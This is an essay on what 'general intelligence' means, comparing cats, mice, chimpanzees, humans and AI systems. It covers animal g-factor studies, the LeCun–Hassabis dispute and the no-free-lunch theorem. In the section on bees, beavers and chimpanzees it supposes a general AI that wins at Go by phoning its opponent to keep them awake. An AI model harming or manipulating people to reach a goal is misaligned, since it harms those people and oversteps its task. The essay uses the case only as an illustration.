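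This kind of training also uses more than human writing. Developers can have a model attempt a programming task many times and reward the attempts that pass tests. A program can pass even if no human would have thought of it, so the intelligence of human writers doesn't limit what the model can learn. Wherever a computer can check the answers, a language model gets some of the direct contact with reality that was supposed to be the mouse's advantage. Redwood Research adds that AI has more difficulty with software that requires clever ideas and can't be built through small improvements.

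Even for base models, the ceiling may be higher than cubefox claims, because predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. For example, a reporter can write that 31 millimetres of rain fell overnight without knowing any meteorology, but a model that has to predict the number from the preceding words would do better if it understood the weather.

A learner doesn't automatically learn everything its sensory data contains. People watched objects fall for many thousands of years before anyone worked out the laws of motion, and nearly everyone who knows those laws today learned them from a book or a teacher.

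The forecast looks better for physical skills, where language models have made less progress. Some researchers have moved to that field for this reason. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) reports that one of them, the computer scientist Louis Castricato, began to feel he was hitting a dead end in his eighth year of studying language models.

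### The cat and the Minecraft player

In another forum argument, a reader disputed a claim in an AI forecast that AI already matched various animals, including cats. The reader argued that cats are "fairly dumb" but seem to have the same sort of general intelligence as people, only much less of it, and that no AI had yet achieved this generality. With enough patience, a trainer can teach some cats to recognise commands and perform tricks, but VPT, an OpenAI program that plays the video game Minecraft, can't learn to do either.

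VPT learned by copying recorded human play and then improved through rewards. It can complete the long series of steps needed to get diamonds, including gathering wood, making tools and mining. The forecaster replied that people train cats with rewards in a similar way, and proposed two thought experiments to make the contest fairer. In one, engineers connect a cat's brain to the game so that its neural commands for looking and moving control the player. The forecaster doubted that any amount of reward would teach the cat to get diamonds. In the other, engineers put the program into a simulation of a cat's life, and the forecaster thought the VPT method could learn to do well there.

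The forecaster agreed that a cat's brain is more general than VPT and uses computation more efficiently. The forecaster and the objector disagreed about whether the cat is more capable "in the sense that matters for AGI". The objector accepted that VPT would very probably beat a trained cat at Minecraft, but took this as a sign of narrow intelligence. The objector thought language models were a better example of generality in AI, because they can do new tasks after seeing a few examples or none.

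The two agreed about which was better at Minecraft and which was more general, but disagreed about what "cat-level" should mean. The forecaster later explained that it meant roughly equal capability and, in the end, economic value. An exact model of even a honey bee's brain might arrive only after AGI, since nobody has much reason to pay for one. A cat is worth little to an employer, so an AI can easily match it by this standard, and matching it is no evidence of generality.

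The thought experiments also compare a training method with an individual animal. The forecaster asked whether the VPT method could master a cat's life, which would mean training another network, or at least retraining the existing one. A cat that learns to sit on command is the same cat and can still hunt. As with AlphaZero, the learning procedure may cover more tasks than any network it produces. The objector also pointed out that the simulated cat's life would be unfair to the program, because real cats start with instincts it wouldn't have. Minecraft is unfair to the cat for a similar reason, since VPT had human players to copy.

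Another participant suggested testing the parts of a brain separately, starting with whether a network could recognise images as well as a cat's visual cortex does. They gave an 80% probability that AI would not outperform an animal at about the level of a cat or a raven if the test allowed for the animal's flexibility. The forecaster answered that networks already matched the human visual cortex at recognising images. That answer is about capability in one domain and leaves open whether any network can see a mouse, chase it and remember where it hid.

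### LeCun's cats

LeCun has used cats in a similar comparison for years. In a February 2024 interview, quoted by the linguistics blog Language Log in *LLM vs. a cat?*, he said a house cat has about 800 million neurons with about 2,000 synapses each, or 1.6 trillion connections. GPT-4 reportedly consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. "So maybe we are at the size of a cat," he said, though he considered the cat smarter.

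These numbers are too uncertain for a precise comparison. In the fictional history from 2021, matching a cat took 32 trillion parameters, twenty times LeCun's figure. A synapse may also do more than a parameter, or less.

But LeCun's point doesn't require precise numbers. If a language model is about the size of a cat's brain and still can't function in a living room, size alone doesn't produce a cat's abilities. This weakens the claim that scale explains nearly everything and fits cubefox's view that the animal's way of learning matters. LeCun similarly says that language models can't lead even to animal-like intelligence because they can't handle real-world data.

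But he uses the cat to show how poorly AI deals with the physical world, which is a claim about capability in an important domain. He doesn't use it as an example of general intelligence, a concept he rejects even for humans.

### Bees, beavers and chimpanzees

The AI alignment article *general intelligence* takes the opposing view, defining general intelligence as the capacity to learn a huge variety of domains without an instinct for each of them. In its example, bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a person can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside it.

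By this definition, a beaver's dam is not evidence of generality, because the beaver's ability to build it came from evolution, much as Deep Blue's ability to play chess came from its programmers. Humans have instincts too, and find it easier to learn to walk than to learn calculus. But people have also mastered calculus, built skyscrapers and developed the theory of relativity, none of which evolution prepared them for.

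The main argument compares humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA with humans and have brains about a third as large, yet humans seem far better at learning an enormous range of subjects. Humans have sent probes to other planets and proved Fermat's last theorem, and evolution can't have selected separately for either ability. The simplest explanation is that some set of changes in the human brain improved the kinds of thinking that both need.

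In the article's example, sailing a ship, forging an anvil and fighting with a spear look like unrelated skills to an ancient Greek. Someone who knew about the brain might notice that all three involve breaking a plan into smaller steps and correcting movements as they happen. If humans are better than chimpanzees at these underlying tasks, they will be better at all three skills. The g factor isn't the relevant evidence here because it only compares people with one another. Similarly, a study of why some pigeons fly faster than others wouldn't tell an engineer how birds stay in the air.

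This view puts less weight on acting in the open world than cubefox does. AlphaGo could plan only in terms of legal Go moves. A general AI trying to win might learn that its opponent needs sleep, that a ringing phone wakes people, and that some internet services can place calls, and then plan to keep its opponent awake by phone. A mouse can act in the same world as the opponent and the phone, but it couldn't learn enough about them to form that plan.

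One objection is that nobody is perfectly general, so humans are just further along a continuum than chimpanzees. For example, no mind of any size could recover a long random password from a securely scrambled version of it, though a tiny program with the password stored could "solve" the puzzle at once. *general intelligence* accepts this but calls it a fallacy to conclude that how much more humans can learn is unremarkable, since a continuum can still contain a very large gap.

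*Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, another forum discussion, contains a bolder argument that human minds differ from animal minds in kind. People can work out why an animal does what it does, even when it outperforms them at some specialised task. If humans were just another species with a limited range, the argument goes, we should sometimes see an octopus succeed by a plan that no person could understand. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people might dismiss the animal behaviour they can't explain as luck or instinct.

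### Two meanings of "general"

Both sides can accept that cats learn from experience, get by in a world that nobody has simplified for them, and will never learn chemistry. cubefox calls cats general because of how they learn and where they act, while *general intelligence* reserves the word for minds that can learn a very wide range of subjects. The two standards rank some systems differently.

| | Learns while acting in the open physical world | Learns many domains without a built-in method for each |
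|---|---|---|
| Cat or mouse | Yes | Few |
| Chimpanzee | Yes | More than a mouse, far fewer than a person |
| Adult human | Yes | Very many |
| Deep Blue | No | None |
| Large language model | No | Very many, mostly in training |

A language model does badly by cubefox's standard and well by the other, while a mouse does the reverse. Two people who disagree about whether a mouse is more general than a chatbot may therefore both be right.

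cubefox's own comparison of a child with a PhD holder makes this harder to see. The child could go on to learn what the graduate knows, but a chimpanzee couldn't, however long it studied. If generality means the ability to learn many kinds of task, the chimpanzee is less general than the child.

cubefox could reply that chemistry is too *hard* for a chimpanzee and doesn't lie outside its range. The chimpanzee would then lack capability, and its generality would be intact. But cubefox could say the same about any subject an animal fails to learn, and nobody can test the reply without an agreed list of domains.

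### The disagreement that remains

Even if everyone agreed on definitions, some factual questions would remain, such as whether an animal's failures are mostly on harder tasks or are scattered among easy ones. By Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' proposed measure, a mouse that could do every task up to some low difficulty would be perfectly general, but a bee that builds a precise honeycomb and fails at much simpler constructions would not. cubefox's view predicts that animals' abilities mostly resemble the hypothetical mouse's, while the argument from instinct predicts many more cases like the bee. Experiments on animal learning can provide evidence on this if researchers measure difficulty without using human performance as the standard.

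The importance of an artificial mouse also depends on how the brain changed between the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees and the first modern humans. If evolution mainly added more of the same tissue, a larger artificial mouse might well learn chemistry. If it also added new mechanisms, as *general intelligence* suggests, researchers would have to discover them, and the artificial mouse would be a less important milestone than cubefox thinks. The threefold increase in brain size over this period is compatible with both explanations.

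The difference may also lie partly outside the brain. In the discussion of the original post, cubefox considered that humans pass knowledge between generations through language, so each person can start from what earlier people discovered. cubefox conceded that if this counts as a step up in generality, it contradicts the claim that humans are hardly more general than other animals. It would also complicate the comparison with chimpanzees, since no one has built a space probe without the accumulated work of others. A person who grew up alone on an island, without language or teachers, would be a fairer match for a chimpanzee, and would learn far fewer subjects than someone who went to school.

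## What animal cognition research shows about general ability

Psychologists who look for general intelligence in animals usually test many members of one species on several tasks and check whether the same individuals do well on all of them. A mouse that learns a maze quickly might also be quick to learn which smell leads to food. The method comes from research on people, and it doesn't measure how wide a range of tasks an animal can learn.

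### The g factor and the pigeons

Spearman introduced the g factor to explain correlations such as the one between pupils' marks in French and English, which was 0.67 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the simplest version of his model, a person's score on test *i* is

$$x_i = \lambda_i\, g + e_i$$

Here *g* is the person's level on the common factor, λ (the test's *loading*) is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and *e* is everything specific to the test. On a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. French had a loading of 0.88, so a loading of 0.76 for English would produce the observed correlation of 0.67 between them.

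The *g* factor is a very reliable finding in people. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, two quite different sets of mental tests will rank the same people in nearly the same order on *g*, though nobody has settled why scores on different tests correlate.

The g factor model describes differences between individuals. If every mouse in a laboratory were identical, there would be no differences to correlate and no g factor, but each mouse could learn just as many things as before. Conversely, a strong g factor can appear among machines that can only do arithmetic. If we tested old pocket calculators, some with corroded contacts, on addition, multiplication and square roots, the damaged ones would do worse on all three, so scores on the three tests would be strongly correlated.

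Studying the differences between pigeons can't reveal how flight works, because all pigeons have wings that produce lift. Nearly all cats likewise share whatever allows cats to learn, so studying the differences between cats can't reveal what it is.

Researchers usually report the strength of a g factor as the share of the variance in scores that it explains, which is about 40% in people. Weak correlations between tasks can produce a share that large. If a study uses five tasks and every pair correlates at 0.25, the first factor in the most common kind of analysis explains (1 + 4 × 0.25)/5, or 40%, of the variance, but an animal's score on one task would predict only about 6% of the variance in its score on another. Even if the five tasks were unrelated, the first factor would explain 20%, and in a sample of 20 animals, chance would typically raise that to about a third.

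### Mice, monkeys and birds

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed the search for a g factor in animals in *The evolution of general intelligence*. They use "general intelligence" to mean reasoning ability and flexible behaviour, and treat a g factor as possible evidence of it that needs further checks. The table shows some of the studies they cover.

| Animals | Tasks | Variance explained by the general factor |
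|---|---|---|
| 40 mice | Six, including mazes, a detour and a plug puzzle | 31% |
| 56 mice | Standard set of five learning tasks | 38% |
| 241 mice | The same five | 38%, with a separate spatial factor in a subsample |
| 60 mice | Six maze, detour and memory tasks, plus controls | 19%, which the researchers did not count as a general factor |
| 30 rhesus macaques | Six memory and relearning tasks | 48% |
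| 11 bowerbirds | Six, including bower maintenance | 44% |
| 16 New Zealand robins | Six, including colour, shape and self-control | 34% |
| 68 border collies | Four detours, following a pointing hand, comparing quantities | 17% |

The evidence is best for mice. In the standard set of tasks, a mouse learns to fear a signal, avoid something unpleasant, find its way through a maze, pick out a smell and navigate in water. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that the first factor from these tasks explains 38–43% of the variance, though the longer list in the review ranges from 27% to 44%.

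Some of these experiments also tested other explanations for the g factor. One compared 43 mice on 21 additional measures, such as swimming speed, grip strength and reactions to stress. Physical ability and fear did not explain it, but mice with higher g scores explored more. Drugs that reduced anxiety made mice explore more without improving their learning, so boldness alone probably isn't the cause. In another experiment, with 26 mice, those with higher g scores were also better at working out what a new item meant by ruling out the familiar ones. This makes it more likely that g in mice is related to reasoning.

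The results for chimpanzees conflict. One team gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks from a set designed for primates, found a g factor, and attributed about half of the variation in it to genes. Another team gave 15 tasks from the same set to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children and found no single factor in either group. Few people would conclude from this that children lack general intelligence, which is a reason not to read too much into a failure to find g.

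### Dogs

*A general intelligence factor in dogs* (Arden and Adams, 2016) reports the border collie results. Dogs that got round a barrier quickly also tended to choose well when a person pointed at food or when they had to compare two quantities. The best-fitting model had three narrower factors (speed on the detours, speed of choosing and accuracy of choosing) with a general factor above them. The four factors together explained 68% of the variance, and the general factor alone explained 17%. The 17% isn't directly comparable with the mouse percentages, because the dog model separates the general factor from the narrower ones.

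Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, criticise this study for using only three kinds of task, one of them unreliable, and a single breed. They tested 129 dogs, including mongrels and dogs of 33 breeds, on seven tasks, such as getting treats out of a wobbling toy and offering a person new behaviours for a reward. They again found a common factor, though it needs further validation. A general factor in dogs therefore isn't peculiar to border collies, but its meaning is still uncertain.

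### Comparing species

A between-species factor, which Burkart and colleagues write as a capital *G*, is more relevant to whether a cat is general, because it shows whether species that do well at one thing also do well at others. An analysis of 62 primate species used counts of published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and extracting hidden food. One factor explained 65% of the variance between species, and species with larger brains tended to score higher on it.

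Reports of clever behaviour in the wild depend on how much people have watched each species. *A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) instead combined test results from 99 individual apes and monkeys of seven species on 17 tasks, and found no general factor. Different species did well on different kinds of task.

Burkart and colleagues suggest that the sample was too noisy and some of the species too similar. They also accept an argument from a commentary by Woodley of Menie and colleagues that tasks far too easy for one species hide real differences. The commentators compared children with chimpanzees and repeatedly removed the tasks on which children varied least. When only three tasks were left, the size of the children's advantage correlated almost perfectly with the tasks' g loadings. This is weak evidence, because three unrelated pairs of numbers will correlate above 0.9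 about one time in seven.

### How little there is on cats

Burkart and colleagues' list of studies that tested individual animals on three or more tasks includes no cats. Elsewhere, their review uses the cat family as an example of instinct, because young cats respond to small moving objects with hunting behaviour. *Effects of Socialization on Problem Solving in Domestic Cats* describes research on cat cognition as sparse compared with research on dogs. Edward Thorndike used cats in his pioneering experiments on learning, shutting them in puzzle boxes that they had to open to reach food, but researchers later turned to other species.

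The existing studies mostly cover one ability at a time, such as learning a maze, learning by trial and error or learning by watching. *Enhancing cognitive functions in aged dogs and cats*, a review of trials of special diets, gives an example of how much more often dogs are tested than cats. The trials tested memory for position nine times in dogs and once in cats, the ability to tell objects apart seven times in dogs and once in cats, and attention five times in dogs and never in cats.

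Cats are also difficult to test. A guest author for the American Veterinary Society of Animal Behavior found that most cats could get food out of a puzzle but preferred to eat from a dish. If some cats are less interested in working for food, they will do badly on every task that rewards them with food, and scores will correlate across tasks even if the cats are equally intelligent. Dexterity could have a similar effect, since cats with a clear preference for one paw open more lids on a food puzzle than cats that use either.

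So nobody can say what share of the variance a g factor would explain in cats. A g factor in cats would not be surprising given the results for mice and dogs, but that is a guess.

### Few animals and few tasks

Many of the animal studies are small. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, notes that earlier searches for a general factor typically tested fewer than 20 animals. In three of those searches, 8, 6 and 12 of the 15 pairs of tasks correlated at less than 0.25. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020) warns that methods which compress many scores into a few factors can give spurious results if misapplied.

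The choice of tasks can also determine whether a study reports a g factor. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, another pheasant study, found a single factor in only 14 of 84 combinations of tasks.

Burkart and colleagues agree that the samples are too small and want other teams to repeat the studies. They reply that small samples can also lead researchers to miss a real general factor, and that in people, sufficiently varied sets of tests all give nearly the same *g*. The pheasant results suggest that this second point doesn't yet hold for animals, whose test sets contain far fewer tasks.

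### Correlations without a general capacity

In a commentary on the review, Rosalind Arden, who led the dog study, and Brendan Zietsch argue that animals could show a g factor without having any general ability. Larger studies would not answer this objection. Random changes to a complicated system usually make it worse, so a harmful mutation that affects several mental abilities will tend to damage all of them, as corrosion does to the calculators. Arden and Zietsch therefore expect a g factor in most animal species, whether or not the species has general intelligence. *G* could arise in a similar way, because a larger or better-connected brain might improve many separate abilities at once.

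Other critics point out that the tasks may have too much in common. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, gives the example of associative learning, the ability to connect a cue with a reward. Many animal tasks require it, so an animal that learns such connections quickly will do well on all of them. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction from which we can't infer how a mind works.

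Burkart and colleagues answer that a *g* factor alone was never meant to be enough evidence of general intelligence. They also rely on its links with other traits, such as attention and working memory in mice. Training a mouse's working memory also raised its *g* score. Across 11 primate species, *G* was closely related to self-control, measured in separate experiments. To test whether health explains *g*, they propose comparing instinctive abilities with learned ones. Poor health should weaken both, so if health explains *g*, abilities of both kinds should correlate, but if general intelligence explains it, the correlations should be weaker among the instinctive abilities.

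This would be a good test of what causes *g*, but it wouldn't measure range. Even if a mouse's *g* score reflected a real capacity for flexible learning, it would only rank the mouse among other mice. The *'animal cognition' directory* lists a 2024 paper by Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues on "possible evidence" of general intelligence in honeybees. If the paper is right, bees and people both have a *g* factor, though people can learn far more things.

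### Several meanings of general intelligence

The philosophers Andrew Buskell and Marta Halina raise a more basic problem. Buskell and Halina (2017), in *Domains of generality*, find that the review describes general ability in several ways that aren't equivalent:

- developing differently in different surroundings
- having a mind that isn't made up of separate specialised parts
- having to learn skills instead of being born with them
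- reasoning
- having something like beliefs, which an animal can use for more than one purpose

Even sea moss satisfies the first. The last is much more demanding, though octopuses may satisfy it. The supposed signs of general intelligence also don't always occur together. In grackles and New Caledonian crows, flexible behaviour was independent of innovation, problem-solving and brain size.

Burkart and colleagues reply that the first meaning is too broad, since an animal whose fur thickens in autumn also adjusts to its surroundings. They welcome experiments on belief-like states, and consider it an open question when an ability that evolved for one purpose can be used for others. For example, some birds remember very well where they hid food, and researchers can test whether they remember other things equally well. This is a better question about generality than whether a g factor exists,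 because it concerns what one animal can do with one ability. But it confirms Buskell and Halina's point that the different meanings need different evidence.

### Giving animal tests to AI

Another line of research gives AI systems the kinds of tests that psychologists designed for animals. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a simulated arena for such tests. Its designers chose animal experiments because psychologists have long adapted the same task to very different species, and because animals could solve a wider variety of tasks than any single AI system of the time.

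The Animal-AI Olympics, a competition held in 2020, tested AI agents on ten categories of animal cognition. Each agent moved around an arena looking for food, as an animal would in a laboratory. Entrants trained their agents without seeing the tests, so the agents needed skills that carried over to new tasks. According to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), even the best agents did much worse than a human child in every category except getting food, internal modelling and judging numbers.

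Unlike a g factor, these results show how widely a single agent can succeed. However, they date from 2020, so they are weak evidence about current AI. The agents were also compared with children, so the results don't show whether they were better or worse than a cat. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues did compare macaques and neural networks on the same pictures, but only on one kind of task.

Later work has concentrated on improving the arena. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) presents a new version as a virtual laboratory for psychologists and AI researchers, and *Articulated Animal AI* gives the agent limbs, so it must control a body while it solves the problem. Adding limbs makes the test more like an animal's situation but the results harder to interpret, because an agent might understand where the food is and fail because it can't walk.

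### What would show that a cat is general?

Thorndike's cats learned to open boxes unlike anything cats encounter in the wild, so cats can learn to solve at least some problems for which they have no instinctive method. The experiments don't show how far this ability extends, because opening boxes for food is only one kind of problem.

Finding a g factor in cats would show only that some cats are better than others at several tasks, perhaps because they are cleverer, healthier or hungrier. Failing to find one would be even less informative, as the two-year-old children show.

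Burkart and colleagues suggest that a more useful experiment would train an animal to solve a problem in one domain and test whether it applies the solution in another. A cat that had learned to pull a string to get food might pull one to open a door or bring a toy closer. Repeating this with many unrelated problems would show how widely the cat's learning carries over, and researchers could give an AI agent the same series. The 2017 review listed no rodent or primate study that tested whether g scores predict this kind of transfer.

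## Are humans general?

Yann LeCun disputes that humans are general intelligences, which people who argue about whether cats and mice qualify usually take for granted. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* discusses a February 2025 talk in which he called AGI a misnomer because human intelligence is itself quite specialised. On a podcast that December, he said that the concept of general intelligence is "really designed to designate human-level intelligence" and that our impression of being general is "simply an illusion". As an example, he said that "we suck" at chess because people lack the speed and memory to search the tree of possible moves, according to The Decoder.

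Demis Hassabis answered on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that brains are "extremely general" and that in theory a general system can learn "anything computable given enough time and memory". He also found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

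LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He granted that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could in principle carry out any computation, but said that efficiency with limited time and memory is what counts.

Much of their disagreement is about vocabulary, since the two men held similar views about the AI systems of the time. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos a month later, both said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it.

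### The case against human generality

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and one other colleague, February 2026) discusses two common reasons for calling humans general. The first is that an educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, walking and abstract reasoning. The second is that people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because people list what humans can do, call the list "general", and then conclude that humans meet the standard.

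The paper argues that evolution fitted humans to the tasks that mattered for survival. Walking across a room feels easy to us because our ancestors depended on it, but it is hard for computers. Chess feels hard to us but turned out to be much easier for computers, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. People adapt very well within the range evolution prepared them for and badly outside it. They don't notice this because tasks that no human can attempt are hard to imagine. "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots," the paper argues, and it concludes that "general" is the wrong word for "human-level".

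The charge of circularity is justified for some definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten domains from tests of human abilities, so a well-educated human was bound to do well. The charge is less justified for definitions based on learning. If generality means being able to learn many domains without an instinct for each, humans could have failed to meet the definition, as most animals do.

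The step from evolution is weaker, because an ability's origin needn't limit what the ability can do. People learn to repair boilers and prove theorems, though their ancestors didn't survive by doing either. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves describe humans as capable of "quickly learning a wide range of incredible things", and many of their opponents use "generality" to mean a wide range of learnable things. LeCun's own idea of intelligence is close to this. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that he likes a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, in which intelligence is "what you do when you don't know".

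### What weak chess shows

The paper's main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. Any good chess program beats him, and such programs are no longer particularly hard to write. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good only "with respect to human performance levels", and that humans in general are bad at chess.

That may be true, but it concerns capability. Carlsen learned chess, and he could learn shogi or Go. If losing to a program made people less general, releasing a stronger program would make every human slightly less general without changing anything about them. The paper's other example, echolocation, has the same weakness. Bats do it far better than people, but some blind people have learned to locate walls by the echoes of tongue clicks.

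The example does support calling humans specialised on one reading of generality. Morris and colleagues measure generality by counting the tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level. If we set that level at the performance of the best existing machine for each task, humans fail at chess, Go, mental arithmetic and much else, and look fairly narrow. But Stockfish passes only at chess, and hardly anything counts as general by this standard.

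LeCun attributes the weakness to a memory too small to search a large tree of moves. That limit will hold people back at every task that needs such a search, including planning routes for a thousand delivery vans. In some domains even the easiest tasks may be beyond the limit, and then low capability shuts people out completely. Predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence might be such a domain, since nobody can do it by thought alone. As with chimpanzees and chemistry, whether we call this a gap in range or a low level of ability depends on whether we count protein folding as a domain of its own.

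### Tasks that people can't notice

The argument from blind spots gives good reason to question the evidence that humans are general. People write the tests and the lists of domains, so both leave out tasks that no one has thought of. Feeling general also does not prove that humans are general.

People have used instruments and mathematics to find many of their own limits, and often to get round them. They know, for example, that they can't see ultraviolet light, recover a password from its secure hash or multiply two thirty-digit numbers in their heads. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025), a blog post that replies to LeCun, treats this ability to find and get round limits as the core of human generality. When people can't solve a problem unaided, they move part of the thinking into symbols, proofs and tools. A mathematician who can't picture a twelve-dimensional space can still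 calculate distances in it.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that there are so many possible functions (rules that assign an output to every input) that a brain can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of them. For example, there are about 10³⁰ black-and-white pictures of ten by ten pixels. If someone sorted them all into two classes at random, recording the result would take one bit per picture, or 10³⁰ bits. That is a quadrillion times more than a brain could hold if it stored 10¹⁵ bits.

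No computer on Earth could hold it either. By this standard every mind and machine is specialised, so we can't learn anything particular about people from the count. Nearly all of those ways of sorting the pictures also have no pattern. Changing one pixel in a picture of a cat would move it to the other class about half the time.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The paper's mathematical support comes from the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which the physicist David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s.

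Suppose there are three kinds of berry, each either safe or poisonous, and a traveller has no reason to think any of the eight possible arrangements likelier than another. The traveller tries the first two kinds and finds both safe. The two remaining arrangements, one with the third kind safe and one with it poisonous, are still equally likely, so the traveller has learned nothing about the third kind. A traveller who always expects the third kind to be like the first will be right in four of the eight arrangements, and so will one who always expects the opposite.

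The same holds for larger problems. Each learning method gets exactly half of the unseen cases right, averaged over every possible way to sort things into two classes. Scientists usually test their theories on new data and keep the one that does best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, concludes that keeping the one that does *worst* would win just as often over all possible problems, if we weight each win by its size.

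Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task, and conclude that such an AGI is not feasible. They also argue that a system that spreads a finite energy supply over infinitely many tasks will have almost none for each, so it will lose to one that concentrates on a few.

The energy argument depends on each task needing its own share of energy. But a child who learns to add in columns can then add any of infinitely many pairs of numbers, even though the effort of learning is practically zero per pair. This is possible because the pairs have enough in common for one method to work on all of them.

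### A world with regular structure

The theorem depends on treating all possible problems as equally likely. Wolpert stresses that the theorem is not an argument for this assumption, though according to *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), he argued in the 1990s that this uniform distribution had a preferred status.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which the result holds for search problems. For a finite set of equally likely problems, all search methods do equally well on average if, and only if, shuffling the values within any problem always gives another problem in the set. If we shuffled the altitudes on a map, summits would stand next to the sea floor, and a hiker looking for the highest point would do no better by walking uphill than by wandering at random. Real landscapes are not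 like that, so the condition fails and walking uphill helps.

Igel and Toussaint also calculate that only a negligible share of all possible sets of problems meets the condition. This is less persuasive than the landscape argument, because nobody drew the world's problems at random from all the possibilities. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) raises this objection to a similar calculation.

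There is also experimental evidence, from Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They point out that random data can hardly ever be compressed. At most one in 512 random sequences of a given length has a description that is ten or more bits shorter. Real-world data compresses well because it contains patterns. They trained networks designed for image recognition on tables of data about airline delays and advertisement clicks, with each row laid out as a picture, and the networks still learned to predict the right answers. They also found that language models assign higher probability to simple sequences than to complex ones, even before any training. They conclude that the structure common to real datasets "nullifies the limitations" of the no free lunch theorem, and that one learner with a preference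 for simple patterns can serve many domains.

Wolpert would object that knowing the world isn't random doesn't tell us which learning method suits it, and that any claim that it has a particular kind of order needs a justification. The philosopher David Hume raised this problem about learning from experience in the eighteenth century, and no theorem has solved it. But it is just as much a problem for specialists. A program that has learned the shapes of 100,000 proteins is not guaranteed to get the next one right. The theorem requires a learner to fit its problems, but there can be many of them, and the class of problems with a simple underlying pattern is enormous.

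The theorem rules out universality, but Hassabis had already accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. The theorem doesn't show that a learner with the range of a human, or a much wider one, is impossible.

Goldfeder and colleagues also make the mathematical argument that planning becomes intractable in the worst case as problems grow. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* answers this kind of argument. Real problems often have regularities that make them much easier than the worst case, or have good approximate solutions. We can also choose to work on the cases we can solve. A courier, for example, needs a short route through an actual city, and one 2% longer than the best will do.

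*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* offers a better argument for LeCun's side. It dismisses the theorem as uninteresting, since nobody needs a mind that works in every environment, but suggests that generalising intelligence might still be very hard, even across the environments we care about. Large organisations have blind spots even though they have more knowledge and working hours than any individual. This argument could be right, but only evidence about actual systems can support it.

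### Unlimited paper, limited time

Hassabis's argument relies on the *Turing machine*, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A person with a pencil can imitate one by following written instructions a step at a time. Given enough paper and time, the person could carry out any program, including Stockfish.

The difficulty is the patience required. If a computer performs a billion simple steps per second and a person performs one, the person would need about 32 years without sleep to do what the computer does in a second. LeCun is right that the theoretical ability is useless in a chess game with a clock.

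Hassabis also wrote of *learning* anything computable, not just running a program supplied by someone else. Legg proved that no fixed learning program can learn everything computable. If a brain works like a program, the proof applies to brains. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore have good reason to deny that humans can adapt to every computable task.

Still, the ability to follow arbitrary instructions isn't trivial. People use it to cook from recipes, fill in tax forms and do long division. Other animals lack it, though computers have it too. But it doesn't show how many things a person could learn in seventy or eighty years, which is the quantity we need to judge how general humans are.

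### General to a degree

Hassabis's "extremely general" and LeCun's "extremely specialised" are compatible descriptions because they rely on different comparisons. Hassabis compares brains with other things in the universe, while LeCun compares what brains do with everything that could be computed.

In 2017 Chollet argued from the no-free-lunch theorem that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that human intelligence is specialised in being human. Yudkowsky replied the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He ranked four ways of predicting whether a coin will land heads (H) or tails (T).

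| Predictor | A coin that lands heads 73% of the time | A coin with some other bias | The sequence HTTHTTHTT… |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives heads a 73% chance | Right from the start | Stays wrong | Stays wrong |
| Laplace's rule | Close after a few hundred flips | Learns it | Settles on a one-in-three chance of heads |
| A person | Learns it roughly | Learns it roughly | Sees the pattern |
| Solomonoff induction | Learns it | Learns it | Sees the pattern, and any other that a short program can generate |

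Laplace's rule says that after *M* heads and *N* tails, the chance of heads on the next flip is

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

so four heads in a row give a chance of 5/6. Solomonoff induction is the ideal predictor that no computer can run. Each predictor in the table copes with more kinds of orderly sequence than the one above it, and none does much worse than the others if the coin is fair and there is nothing to learn. Generality in this sense has no need of a perfect case. Yudkowsky adds that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, because the problems that humans solve are more general than the problem of being an octopus.

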